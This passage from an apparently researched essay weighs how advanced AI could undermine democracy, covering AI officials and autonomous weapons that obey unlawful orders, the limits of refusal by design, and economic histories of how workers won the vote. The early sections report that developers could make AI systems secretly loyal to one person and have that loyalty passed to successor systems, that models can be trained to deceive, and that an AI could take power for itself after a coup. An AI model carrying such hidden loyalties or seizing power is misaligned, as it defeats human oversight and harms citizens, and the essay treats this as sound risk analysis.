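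AI could replace officials sooner, because office work doesn't require robots. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put his instructions first and only briefly check whether those instructions are legal. Human officials can resign rather than carry out an order. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned before a third official carried out the order. The public saw from the resignations that something was wrong, and Nixon had to leave office ten months later. An AI official that complied with such an order would not give the public that warning.

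### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Engineers could try to build weapons that refuse unlawful orders. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed making autonomous weapons subject to courts, legislation and senior human overseers. A court or legal panel might hold an "off switch", developers might train the systems to seek out legitimate authority, or governments might require both.

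In principle, such a machine could do better than people. A system that reliably refused to shoot unarmed civilians would have refused at Józefów, where almost everyone obeyed, and fear of looking weak in front of comrades would not have affected it.

Davidson and colleagues give several reasons why building military AI to refuse illegal orders might fail. The head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces, so obeying him looks correct until he orders a coup. In a constitutional crisis, judges and ministers may disagree about what is legal. An AI system that gets all its information from its commanders is easy to deceive, and a leader with a powerful AI adviser could search for a legal argument that the system would accept but human soldiers might see through.

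There are also ways around a sound chain of command. The head of an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to him and have them pass that loyalty on to the systems they help design, until the army was using some of them. Someone with far better hacking tools than anyone else could take over many weapons at once. A small group might build its own drones in secret, if AI could design and manufacture them without human workers who might expose the group. The report judged in 2025 that developers could already train models to deceive, but only crudely and in ways that were easy to discover.

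Copies of one system also lack the variety that makes mutinies possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 500 soldiers independently has a 2 per cent chance of refusing an order. About ten will refuse, and almost certainly at least one will. If the 500 are instead copies of a single AI that all make the same choice, there is a 98 per cent chance that they all obey and a 2 per cent chance that they all refuse. The average number of refusals is the same, but a crowd facing them can no longer count on a first mutineer whom others might follow.

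Perhaps the greatest weakness of refusal by design is that someone has to decide what the machines will refuse. In a democracy, parliament and the courts could insist on safeguards before the army buys the machines. A dictator who already controls the developers would have little reason to install any. Refusal by design is therefore a way to prevent a coup in a democracy, but it offers much less to people already living under a dictatorship.

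### Rival forces

A coup may face resistance from other armed groups in the country or from foreign armies. But Davidson and colleagues point out that it can succeed with very few troops if those forces stay out of it. Ten soldiers carried out the coup in Ghana in 1981, and 60 deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. They also mention the 150 who overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, though French troops put him back in office within days.

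To preserve rival forces, the three authors recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no one person control enough of it to stage a coup. They think the danger is much greater if one AI project is far ahead of the rest, because its owners could hack or outfight everyone else. If several projects stay roughly equal, seizing power would be harder, though a head of state could still misuse weapons lawfully under their command.

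Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people will have their "fingers on the button". He doubts that nuclear weapons or anti-drone defences would be enough protection against a country with much better AI. He argues that even a balance of power between countries might not help their citizens, because each government could repress its own people with machines they couldn't resist. Von Knebel discusses the opposite possibility, that autonomous weapons will spread to groups outside the state. Governments might then still have to be somewhat cautious in how they treat their people, but terrorists would have the weapons too.

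The machines could also become the ruler's rivals. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the report, says that anyone who seized power through AI would have to trust it and could not easily use people to control it. Davidson and colleagues agree that such a coup might succeed only until the AI took power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it would not help the population, which would have lost its leverage over its rulers whether a person or the AI held power.

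### Autonomous weapons and the law in 2026

Some weapons have chosen their own targets for decades. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area, looks for radar transmitters and dives into them without further orders. By 2025 some Ukrainian drones could steer themselves over the last stretch to a target an operator had picked, even if the radio link was jammed. But Amodei wrote in January 2026 that drone warfare in Ukraine was not yet fully autonomous. Controlling a city is far harder than recognising a radar or following a tank, because a machine would have to tell protesters from bystanders and decide when to stop using force, although a ruler who did not care whom he killed could do without some of these abilities.

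Few legal rules limit the use of autonomous weapons at home. A US Defense Department directive from 2012, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban autonomous weapons, and the department can change it without asking Congress. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally keeps federal troops out of police work, but the Insurrection Act lets the president send them in under certain conditions. Both laws govern who may use force, and neither mentions autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for further talks on these weapons, and three voted against. The talks have mainly concerned war, and a treaty on war would not necessarily cover a government's own police.

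American police have already killed with a robot, though a person was controlling it. In Dallas in 2016, police used one to carry explosives to a gunman who had killed five officers. San Francisco's supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, but reversed the decision a week later after protests. In June 2026 Amodei was still calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons within the United States, including their use by police.

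## Why industrialisation also gave workers political power

In 1830 at most 3 per cent of England's population could vote. By the end of 1918 almost every British man over 21 could, along with many women over 30. The landowners and merchants who controlled Parliament had gradually agreed to share power with people who were likely to tax them. Much of industrial Europe went through similar changes, which are hard to explain if industry only helped rulers to dominate everyone else.

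### Force, concessions or the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that European elites extended the franchise, the right to vote, because they feared a revolution. Their model has a rich elite in power and a poor majority without it. In most years the poor are too badly organised to threaten anyone. Occasionally, for example in a slump or after a lost war, they could overthrow the government. The elite then has three options:

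1. It can use force, which costs money and disrupts the economy.
2. It can tax itself and give the money to the poor, but stay in power.
3. It can extend the vote, after which the majority sets the taxes.

The 2000 paper covers only concessions and the vote. Acemoglu's 2024 lecture slides, *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, add repression as an option for the elite. If the elite does not use force, the poor decide whether to revolt. In the model, a revolution always succeeds and leaves the rich with nothing, but it destroys part of the economy, so the poor will accept a good enough offer.

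Concessions cost the elite less than democracy does, because the elite can stop paying once the threat of revolt has passed. The poor know this, and they can revolt now but perhaps not next year, so they may prefer a revolution to a promise that the elite will have no reason to keep. The vote is easier to trust because it lets the poor set taxes even in years when they can't threaten revolt.

This leads to the odd prediction that the elite can avoid extending the vote if workers are organised well enough to threaten it nearly every year. Such frequent threats force the elite to keep paying workers, which makes its promises of future payments believable. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, with the strongest labour movement in Europe, got a welfare state before democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

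In Germany, Bismarck combined force, concessions and a vote with limited power, although the model treats these as alternatives. All German men over 25 could vote for the national parliament from 1871, but it could not appoint ministers. Bismarck banned socialist organisations from 1878 and introduced health insurance in 1883.

### How expensive repression has to be

An example with invented numbers shows when an elite would choose democracy over force. In a society of 100 people with an average income of 100, the richest ten hold half of all income, so each has 500, and the other 90 have about 56 each. A democratic government would tax everyone at 20 per cent and share the money equally, but the tax would waste 2 per cent of average income, for instance because people would work less.

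A rich person would pay 100 in tax and get 18 back, which leaves 418. Democracy therefore costs him 82, or 16.4 per cent of his income. If repression costs the elite more than about 16 per cent of its income, it is better off with democracy. In general, the threshold is

*(t(s − n) + nw) / s*

where *t* is the tax rate, *s* is the elite's share of income, *n* is its share of the population and *w* is the waste as a share of average income. Here that gives (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.02) / 0.5 = 0.164.

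Industry can raise the cost of repression above this threshold. If the elite's income comes from mines and factories, a crackdown that shuts them for ten weeks costs the elite about 19 per cent of a year's income, before it pays any soldiers.

The example assumes that the elite has to use force every year. If the threat instead arises in only one year out of four, and the elite values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, it would accept repression that cost about half its income in a dangerous year, because democracy would tax it in the quiet years as well. Concessions made only in dangerous years would be worth about a third as much to the poor as a permanent tax at the same rate. A rare threat therefore makes concessions less believable but repression easier to afford, so whether the elite grants the vote or uses force depends on what repression costs.

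Giving the poor the vote may also not be enough to prevent a revolution. In the example, democracy raises a poor person's income from 56 to 62. The poor would gain more from a revolution if it destroyed less than about 44 per cent of the economy, and they would not revolt even without democracy if it destroyed more than half. Democracy prevents a revolution only between those two figures. A higher tax would widen the range but also give the elite more reason to use force. In Acemoglu's version, democracy is therefore most likely in countries with moderate inequality.

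The model assumes that poor voters will vote to tax the rich. British taxes did rise from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927, though the First World War accounts for part of that. Across countries, however, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues find in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* that democracy does not uniformly reduce inequality after tax. An elite that expects to keep its influence over elected governments has less to fear from elections, so the example may overstate how much the elite would lose under democracy.

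### Factories, railways and coal

Large workplaces made it easier for people to act together. Peasants lived far apart and often could not tell whether the next village would join a revolt. In 1917 the Putilov works in Petrograd employed about 30,000 people, who could discuss a strike at the gate in the morning and march into the city centre by the afternoon. Acemoglu and Robinson's model largely leaves out the difficulty of organising collective action by treating all the poor as one player.

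A strike also does more damage where other industries depend on the strikers. The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argued in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that coal gave workers unusual power. Most of an industrial country's energy came from a few coalfields and travelled through a few railway lines and ports. Miners, railwaymen and dockers could therefore stop factories where none of them worked. Miners also worked underground in small groups, where managers could hardly watch them. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average for workers in major industries.

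Oil needed fewer workers than coal, and most of them stayed above ground, where managers could see them. Pumps and pipelines did much of the work that railwaymen did for coal. If dockers in one port went on strike, a tanker could sail to another. Mitchell thought this was one reason American officials encouraged Western Europe to switch from coal to oil after 1945.

Belgium is one of the clearest cases of a strike winning workers the vote. In April 1893 parliament rejected universal male suffrage, and the Belgian Workers' Party called a general strike. Troops and militia killed more than a dozen people, but parliament gave way within a week, and the electorate grew from about 137,000 to 1.37 million. But parliament gave extra votes to men with property or education. A second general strike, in 1902, failed to end this system, and Belgian men did not vote on equal terms until 1919.

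Workers who control a choke point do not always win. About a million British miners went on strike in 1912 and won a minimum wage law. In the General Strike of 1926, railwaymen and other workers stopped work to support the miners, but the government had stored coal and recruited volunteers to drive lorries and trains. Union leaders called off the strike after nine days. The miners stayed out for months but lost.

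Coal also cannot be the main reason countries became democratic. Germany had a lot of it and kept its Kaiser until 1918, while Norway mined almost none and gave nearly all men the vote in 1898. Mitchell's argument is better at explaining why governments took certain workers seriously.

### Workers who were hard to replace

Employers can replace strikers more easily if the job takes a day to learn. The political scientist Boix argues in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (2023) that the first factories mostly needed unskilled people. In American manufacturing, the proportion of skilled workers fell from 39 per cent in 1850 to 23 per cent in 1910. In Britain, the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, fell from about 60 per cent in 1800 to 45 per cent by 1845. Rich people had a lot to lose from democracy and resisted it.

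Electric motors and assembly lines later required workers who could read instructions and repair machines. Wages rose and incomes became more equal, so elites had less reason to fear the majority. By 1914 about a fifth of independent countries held competitive elections in which all men could vote, and after the First World War 42 per cent did.

This argument explains why democracy spread in the twentieth century better than it explains how it began. France gave all men the vote in 1848, and Britain gave it to many working men in 1867, long before the assembly line. Economic historians also disagree about how badly off early factory workers were. Koppl (2024), in *On Democracy and Capitalism*, argues that British workers' wages rose from the start of the Industrial Revolution and that this wealth later helped them to build movements for political rights. Boix points out that British men were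 shorter on average in 1850 than in 1760. Both can be right, since people in crowded, dirty cities could earn more and still be less healthy. But Koppl's account implies that reform came because workers had the money to organise, while Boix's implies that it came because the rich came to have less to fear from them.

Educated workers may also have given employers a direct interest in reform. Von Knebel notes that schools could make the whole economy richer, so some redistribution began to benefit the elite too. But he adds that an individual factory owner had little reason to pay for schools, because the gains would take decades and go mostly to other people.

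### Votes for soldiers and taxpayers

Mass armies gave governments another reason to bargain. Von Knebel reviews research finding that many European countries adopted universal suffrage around the time of major wars. A government that asks people to risk their lives can promise to look after them later, but soldiers have as much reason as strikers to doubt that promise. The vote gives them some means of holding the government to it.

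Britain's 1918 reform explicitly linked the vote to military service. Men normally had to be 21 to vote, but those who had served in the war could vote at 19, while many conscientious objectors lost the vote for five years. Swedish reformers had campaigned under the slogan "one man, one vote, one gun" after the country extended conscription in 1901. In 1971 the United States lowered the voting age to 18, partly because it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam.

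But governments often raised armies without giving the soldiers votes. Prussia, the largest German state, had general conscription from 1814, yet its parliament had an extremely unequal voting system until 1918. In April 1917, with the war going badly and food short, the Kaiser promised to reform it after the war. The Prussian lower house rejected equal votes in May 1918, when Germany seemed to be winning again, and a revolution imposed them that November. France recruited nearly 200,000 West Africans in the First World War and gave few of them the vote.

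States also had to pay for wars, and von Knebel reports that citizens demanded votes in return for higher taxes. This kind of bargain can favour the rich. Prussia divided its voters into three classes that each paid a third of the taxes and had an equal say in choosing parliament. In 1908 the top class contained about 4 per cent of voters and the bottom class 82 per cent.

Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, because countries where many citizens own guns are not noticeably more democratic. That is good evidence against the idea that private weapons keep governments in check, but it is little evidence about the power of strikes, because railway workers can stop the trains without guns.

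### Riots and the Reform Act of 1832

The British reform of 1832 is a good test of whether fear changed how people voted, because riots broke out between two elections. From August 1830, farm labourers in southern and eastern England burned barns and smashed the threshing machines that were taking away their winter work. These became known as the Swing riots, after "Captain Swing", the invented name signed on the rioters' threatening letters. The Whigs, who favoured a limited extension of the vote, formed a government in November, and the election of spring 1831 was in effect a referendum on their reform bill.

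Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many had happened within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They compared these counts with the share of seats pro-reform candidates won in 1831, taking account of the previous election's result. Constituencies with more riots nearby moved further towards reform. In their simplest estimates, the riots account for about half of the national gain in pro-reform seats.

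Labourers might have rioted more in places that were already turning to the Whigs. Aidt and Franck therefore also used travel time from Sevenoaks in Kent, where the riots began, to predict how many riots each constituency would have. This method produced larger effects, enough to account for the whole gain. It is valid only if travel time from Sevenoaks affected the election solely through the riots, which is debatable because Sevenoaks is close to London. It is more reassuring that the riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which was held before most of the riots happened.

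The same two economists got a different answer when they studied how members of parliament voted on the bill, which passed its second reading in the House of Commons by 302 votes to 301 on 22 March 1831. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, they find that petitions and peaceful meetings influenced members more than fear of revolution did. Violence in towns had some effect, but violence in the countryside had none. Some members also supported the bill because their area would gain seats. One likely reason for the difference is that voters lived close to the burning barns, while most members did not live in their constituencies.

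The riots are better evidence that threats can win reform than that industry made workers threatening, because the rioters worked on farms. They also did not get the vote. The Act raised the electorate from 2 or 3 per cent of the English population to between 4 and 6 per cent, mostly by adding people with some property. Industrial towns mattered later, when the House of Lords blocked the bill in May 1832 and protests in the Midlands and the North helped persuade the king to support it. Aidt and Franck also report widespread fear in late 1830 that farm labourers and city workers would rise together.

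Factory workers played a larger part in the reform of 1867, which nearly doubled the electorate to about 2.5 million and made the working class a majority of voters in the towns. It followed a sharp economic downturn and riots in London's Hyde Park. Some historians explain it by party rivalry instead, because Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed a more generous bill than the Liberal one they had just defeated. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the electorate grew by 145 per cent in the boroughs, where the Conservatives were weak, but only 45 per cent in the counties, where they were strong. The Conservatives also lost the next election. This makes vote-winning an unconvincing motive, although politicians can misjudge elections. Both parties tried to shape a reform they thought they could no longer avoid.

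### Revolutions in neighbouring countries

Britain is only one country, and its elite was unusually willing to compromise. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen therefore studied voting rights across Europe between 1820 and 1938 in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014). They could not measure rulers' fear of revolution directly, and unrest at home was a poor substitute because a government about to extend the vote may encourage or prevent protest. They instead used revolutionary events in nearby countries. A revolution in Paris, for example, could frighten a Danish king but was not caused by Denmark's voting laws.

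They found that such events made governments more likely to extend the vote. Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015) recounts, for instance, that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all introduced democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany. The weakness of this method is that news of a revolution spreads ideas as well as fear. Danish reformers may have become more hopeful while the king became more afraid.

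### Do countries become democratic as they grow richer?

If industry gives workers leverage, industrial countries should be more democratic. They usually are, but researchers dispute whether development is the cause. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset started the argument with *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959). Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi challenged the usual interpretation of the pattern in *Modernization* (1997), and Carles Boix and Susan Stokes answered them in *Endogenous Democratization* (2003). Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, James Robinson and Pierre Yared then questioned whether there was a causal link at all in *Income and Democracy* (2008).

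| Study | Countries and years | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipset | Europe, English-speaking countries and Latin America around 1950 | Wealth, industry, schooling and city life in more and less democratic countries | More democratic countries were richer and more industrial |
| Przeworski and Limongi | 135 countries, 1950 to 1990 | The chance each year that a dictatorship or a democracy would fall | Income did little to bring democracy about, but rich democracies survived |
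| Boix and Stokes | Countries since the middle of the 19th century | The same chances over a longer period | Higher income also helped to bring democracy about, especially before 1950 |
| Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson and Yared | Most countries, mainly 1960 to 2000 | Whether a country became more democratic as its own income rose | No clear effect |

Lipset's averages cannot show whether wealth led to democracy or the other way round. In his European and English-speaking group, average income per head was $695 in the stable democracies and $308 in the other countries. Some of that gap may result from democracy. Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read* quotes an estimate that countries that become democratic have about 20 per cent higher income per head over the next three decades.

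Przeworski and Limongi examined separately whether wealth helps countries become democracies and whether it helps them remain democracies. If dictatorships fell equally often in rich and poor countries, but democracies lasted only in rich ones, most rich countries would eventually be democracies even though wealth had never helped to overthrow a dictator. In their data, no democracy fell in a country with a higher income per head than Argentina had in 1975, the year before its army seized power.

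Boix and Stokes objected that 1950 was too late a starting point for the data. By then most of the early industrial countries were already democracies, so few rich dictatorships were left, and those were probably unusual. When they went back to the nineteenth century, they found that higher income did make a change to democracy more likely. Their result matters more for the history of industrial workers than one based only on data from 1950 onward, because it covers the period when factories and strikes were spreading.

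The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but something that happened centuries ago could have caused both differences. Acemoglu and his three co-authors therefore compared each country only with its own past, and the connection between income and democracy disappeared. This method removes a serious source of error, but it may miss slow political changes because it covers only forty years. When they looked back as far as 1500, they found that the countries that had grown richest had also become more democratic, but they attributed this mostly to differences in early institutions.

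In data from 1900 to 2017, Boix also allowed for fixed differences between countries and found that both higher income and greater equality went with democracy. But he had to estimate many of the earlier inequality figures from later ones. The safest conclusion is that wealth helps democracies survive. It probably also helped create them in the first century of industry, but the evidence for that is weaker.

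Income is a poor measure of workers' leverage, because oil can make a country rich even if its rulers need few of its workers. Boix finds that the rich dictatorships are mainly oil exporters. The sociologist Adaner Usmani used a closer measure in *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2018). He estimated people's ability to disrupt the economy from the share who worked in industries such as manufacturing, mining and transport. He also accounted for the power of landlords, whom Barrington Moore had also considered a major obstacle to democracy. In Jacobin's *To Save Democracy, We Need Class Struggle*, Usmani sums up his finding that democracy "has its origins in the capacity of the poor to disrupt" the lives of the rich.

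Usmani counts jobs, not strikes. Countries with many factory workers also tend to have bigger cities and more schools, so it is hard to be sure that the threat of disruption is what gave workers political power. His result still fits Belgium in 1893 better than a theory about average income does.

### Russian workers after 1905

Russian workers showed their leverage in October 1905 by stopping nearly all the trains in the empire. Much of the army was still in the Far East after the war with Japan. Sergei Witte, Tsar Nicholas II's leading minister, told him to grant a constitution or appoint a military dictator. Nicholas promised an elected parliament, the Duma. In December the army crushed an armed uprising in Moscow. In June 1907 Nicholas dissolved the second Duma and changed the electoral law so that landowners chose about half of the electors.

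In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the vote is a believable promise because nobody can take it back. Nicholas could take it back because he still controlled the army and the ministers. He lost power in 1917 when he lost control of the army, but workers did not keep the political rights they had won. The Bolsheviks received about a quarter of the votes for a Constituent Assembly that November and closed it by force in January 1918, after it had met for one day.

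Civil war then destroyed much of the workers' bargaining power. Factories closed for lack of fuel, people left the cities to find food, and Petrograd had lost roughly two-thirds of its population by 1920. Strikes broke out there in February 1921, followed by a sailors' revolt at the nearby Kronstadt naval base. The government arrested strikers and stormed the base, but it also brought in food and let peasants sell their surplus grain. This concession did not include voting rights, and Stalin withdrew it when he forced the peasants into collective farms.

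By then workers had no independent organisation to resist Stalin. The Communist Party controlled the unions, and in 1929 he removed their leader, Mikhail Tomsky, who had wanted them to defend wages. The unions' main job became raising output. Thousands of textile workers in the Ivanovo region still went on strike in April 1932, after the government cut their rations. Officials sent in more food and arrested the organisers. Individual workers could use the labour shortage to get better jobs, as Kotkin found in Magnitogorsk, but anyone who tried to organise others risked a camp or, in 1937, execution.

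### German workers in 1920 and 1933

In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared a new government under Wolfgang Kapp. The elected ministers fled, and the unions and Social Democrats called a general strike, which some 12 million people joined. The trains stopped, Berlin had no gas or electricity, and civil servants would not carry out Kapp's orders. He gave up after four days.

Hitler faced no such strike in 1933. About 6 million Germans were registered as unemployed that winter, so many potential strikers had no job to leave, and the rest were easy to replace. The Communists and Social Democrats were bitter rivals and did not act together. The president had appointed Hitler legally, whereas Kapp had seized power, and many union leaders hoped that their organisations would survive if they were cautious. Other European countries also lost their democracies in these years.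 Koppl cites the economist Gerhard Wegner's count of 13 that began the interwar period as democracies and ended it as authoritarian regimes.

On 2 May 1933, the day after a huge official celebration of labour, Nazi stormtroopers occupied union offices across Germany and arrested the leaders. The party put workers into its own German Labour Front, which could not call strikes, and state officials called trustees of labour took over regulating wages. Unemployment had nearly disappeared by 1938, so workers were scarce again, but they could use their leverage only individually, mainly by moving to employers who paid more. The government responded with limits on wages and on changing jobs.

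The Nazi government still made concessions when enough people resisted at once. In September 1939 it abolished extra pay for overtime and for work at night and on Sundays. Many workers then stayed at home or refused overtime, and the government restored most of the payments within a few months. The historian Tim Mason argued that Nazi leaders were afraid of another revolution like the one in 1918, which helps explain why they were so careful about German workers' pay and food.

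War made the regime need workers more, but it did not make the workers more powerful. People who stopped work in an arms factory risked prison or a concentration camp, and by the last years of the war many also feared what would happen to them if Germany lost. A strike would also have had to unite Germans with the many Poles and Ukrainians in those factories. Germans often supervised these foreign workers, whom the police could hang for disobedience.

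## What changes if rulers no longer need human labour

The Nazi government fed its Soviet prisoners better once it needed them in mines and factories. The regime was still inhumane, but its need for labour gave it a reason to keep some of its victims alive. A ruler with advanced AI might have no such reason, because machines would do the work better than people forced to do it. Ordinary people would then have more to fear from neglect or exclusion than from exploitation.

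The Scottish Highlands went through something similar on a small scale when landlords stopped needing their tenants' labour. During the wars with Napoleon, landlords in the west made large profits from kelp, seaweed that their tenants burned to make alkali for glass and soap works. *The Making of the Crofting Community* (James Hunter, 1976) describes how landlords backed a law of 1803 that made the passage to America more expensive, to keep their workers from leaving. After the wars, cheaper alkali ruined the kelp trade. Many landlords now wanted their land for sheep, and they began paying for ships to take their tenants away. In 1851 the owner of Barra and South Uist sent well over a thousand people to Canada, some of them by force. These emigrants could at least find land and paid work in Canada. If AI did most of the work everywhere, emigrants would find no country where employers needed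 them.

### Why elites might stop sharing power

Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, made the basic argument in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021). He starts from Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites accept democracy when resisting it would cost them more. He then asks what would happen if machines could do everything that workers, soldiers and police do, and expects four changes:

1. Strikes and draft resistance would no longer put pressure on anyone.
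2. Automated police would make revolts less dangerous to the elite.
3. Most people would live on welfare payments, so they would have more reason to vote for heavy taxes on the rich.
4. Schools and other public services would no longer make the elite richer by making workers more productive.

Garfinkel estimated a roughly four in five chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a much smaller share of people will live in democracies than today. He warned readers not to take the number too seriously. The estimate rests partly on the fact that nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, while widespread democracy is only about two centuries old. This historical argument is weak because some trends reverse after two centuries and others, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, last far longer, and nobody has counted how often each happens.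 The economic argument does not need such a count, but it applies only if human work loses nearly all its value.

Von Knebel adds that democracies may lose their competitive advantages. They have tended to win wars and handle information better than dictatorships, but AI could let a dictator do both without a free society. He also describes a vicious circle in which inequality makes redistribution more expensive for the rich, who then fight it harder, which increases inequality. He thinks irrelevance is harder to resist than exploitation, because exploited workers can threaten to stop working.

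Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the argument to companies as well as governments. They think powerful organisations invest in people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. The "intelligence curse" is the loss of the financial reason once AI earns the money. A common objection is that parents will always want human teachers. They reply that parents may want them, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has no incentive to fund the schools.

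This reply underrates the second reason. Rich democracies spend about 8 per cent of GDP on public pensions, although few pensioners will work again. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and their children do not want to support them alone. The intelligence curse would therefore be much weaker in a country where votes still decided who governs. To show that democracies are in danger, Drago and Laine also need to argue that votes will lose their influence.

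Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that financiers, skilled people and labourers have always depended on one another, and that democratic institutions grew out of this dependence along with empathy and national identity. If AI ended the dependence, elites would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and none to support a basic income. They might withdraw into something like palaces and have little contact with anyone else. Carvalho compares the worst outcome with what colonialism did to indigenous societies, but considers it an unlikely catastrophe worth preparing for. It is unclear how quickly empathy and national identity would fade once people stopped needing one another's work.

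### A seizure of power or a slow drift

Garfinkel and von Knebel mostly describe elites who stop supporting democracy because it no longer benefits them. In a coup, a few people take power on purpose, perhaps with automated soldiers. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if nobody set out to take it.

In their account, a company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have done so, a ministry because AI is faster, and an army because a rival army is ahead. Each decision is reasonable, and each AI system may do exactly what its owner asks. But governments and markets have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. In the United States, workers' pay has made up about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI did the work,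 most of the money now paid to workers would go elsewhere, and production would shift to serve whoever received it.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In the milder one, people live comfortably and still vote, but ministers rely on AI to draft laws that few voters can understand, and elections change very little. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

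The most original argument is that redistribution could make people richer but politically weaker. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would replace lost wages. But citizens who once paid for the government would then depend on it for money, which would give it leverage over them.

The milder outcome might not count as a dictatorship under the definition used so far, because it does not require a person or small group to be in charge. It would also be harder to prevent than a coup, because safeguards that stop a general from misusing military AI would not stop a ministry from replacing its clerks with AI.

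One weakness of the argument about drift is that it relies on voters accepting changes that harm them for many years, even though some of the people losing their jobs would be influential lawyers, managers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI companies would use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, and that countries which held back would fall behind. The second reply is convincing for weapons, where falling behind a rival can be fatal, but less so for courts and local government, which do not compete directly with anyone abroad. The paper also gives no estimate of how fast this would happen.

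Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* distinguishes three dangers: deliberate seizures of power, economic change, and people losing the ability to understand what is happening and organise against it. The experts she consulted disagreed about which matters most. She thinks the three dangers could reinforce one another, since a group that AI had made extremely rich could more easily buy political influence and then seize power.

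### The elite's choice when repression is cheap

Changing two numbers in the earlier example of an elite choosing between force and the vote illustrates these writers' argument. Suppose advanced AI lets the richest tenth of society receive 90 per cent of all income instead of half, and automated police reduce the cost of repression to 2 per cent of the elite's income. Average income is still 100, and a democratic government would still tax everyone at 20 per cent and share the money equally. These numbers, like the first set, are invented.

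| | Industrial example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Elite's share of all income | 50% | 90% |
| Income of a rich person | 500 | 900 |
| Income of a poor person | 56 | 11 |
| Income of a poor person under democracy | 62 | 27 |
| Cost of democracy to the elite | 16.4% of its income | 18% of its income |
| Cost of repression to the elite | 19%, if a crackdown closes mines and factories for ten weeks | 2% |
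| Cheaper for the elite | Democracy | Repression |

The cost of democracy is now (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.02) / 0.9 = 0.18, or 18 per cent. Inequality is far higher than before, but at the same tax rate democracy costs the elite only slightly more. The elite would still narrowly prefer democracy if repression still cost 19 per cent, so the outcome changes because the cost of repression has fallen.

But the tax rate would probably change. Voters with an income of 11 might well want to tax the rich at 50 per cent, and democracy would then cost the elite about 45 per cent of its income. Since repression would cost it 2 per cent, the elite would choose democracy only if it were sure that taxes would stay at about 2 per cent.

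Cheap repression also limits what the poor could get without the vote. Repression would cost the elite 2 per cent, or 180, which is 2 for each of the 90 poor people, so the elite would never pay them more than that to keep the peace. In this example the poor have a much stronger motive to revolt than industrial workers did, because a successful revolution would leave them better off even if it destroyed almost nine-tenths of the economy. But they are also much less able to bring about change.

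The figure of 2 per cent is based on the assumption that nobody can disrupt an economy that runs without workers. Such an economy would still have data centres, power lines and chip factories, and a few saboteurs could do expensive damage to them. This would give some leverage to small groups willing to commit sabotage, but not to a majority who merely stopped cooperating.

The example also treats the rich as a single actor. A billionaire who helps abolish elections may lose the courts' protection against whoever ends up in charge. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when the police arrested him in 2003, and he spent ten years in prison while a state company took over most of his oil business. Hadshar similarly argues that most powerful people today have an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power because they could lose out to a rival. Fear of one another might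 lead them to protect democracy even if they no longer feared workers, though they might settle for courts and voting rights that served only themselves.

### What oil has done to politics

Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on their people's work, are the closest existing equivalent to states that do not need workers. The political scientist Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries which exported more oil were less democratic, even outside the Middle East. He suggested three reasons: oil revenue lets a government keep taxes low and spending high, so fewer people demand a say; it pays for police and soldiers; and it can make a country rich without moving its people into the kinds of jobs that gave industrial workers power. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Ross calculated that oil states were 50 per cent more likely than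 others to be autocratic.

*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make countries less democratic. Haber and Menaldo compared countries with their own past, using data that went back to 1800 in some cases. They did this because countries also differ in ways that have nothing to do with oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was a monarchy before anyone found oil there, so comparing it with Denmark cannot show how oil affected its government.

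Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data for *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil did harm the prospects for democracy, but only from about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Then governments nationalised the industry, and the money went to rulers. This answer is plausible, but it relies on a much shorter period than Haber and Menaldo's. On balance, the evidence better supports the claim that oil money helps dictators stay in power than the claim that it turns democracies into dictatorships.

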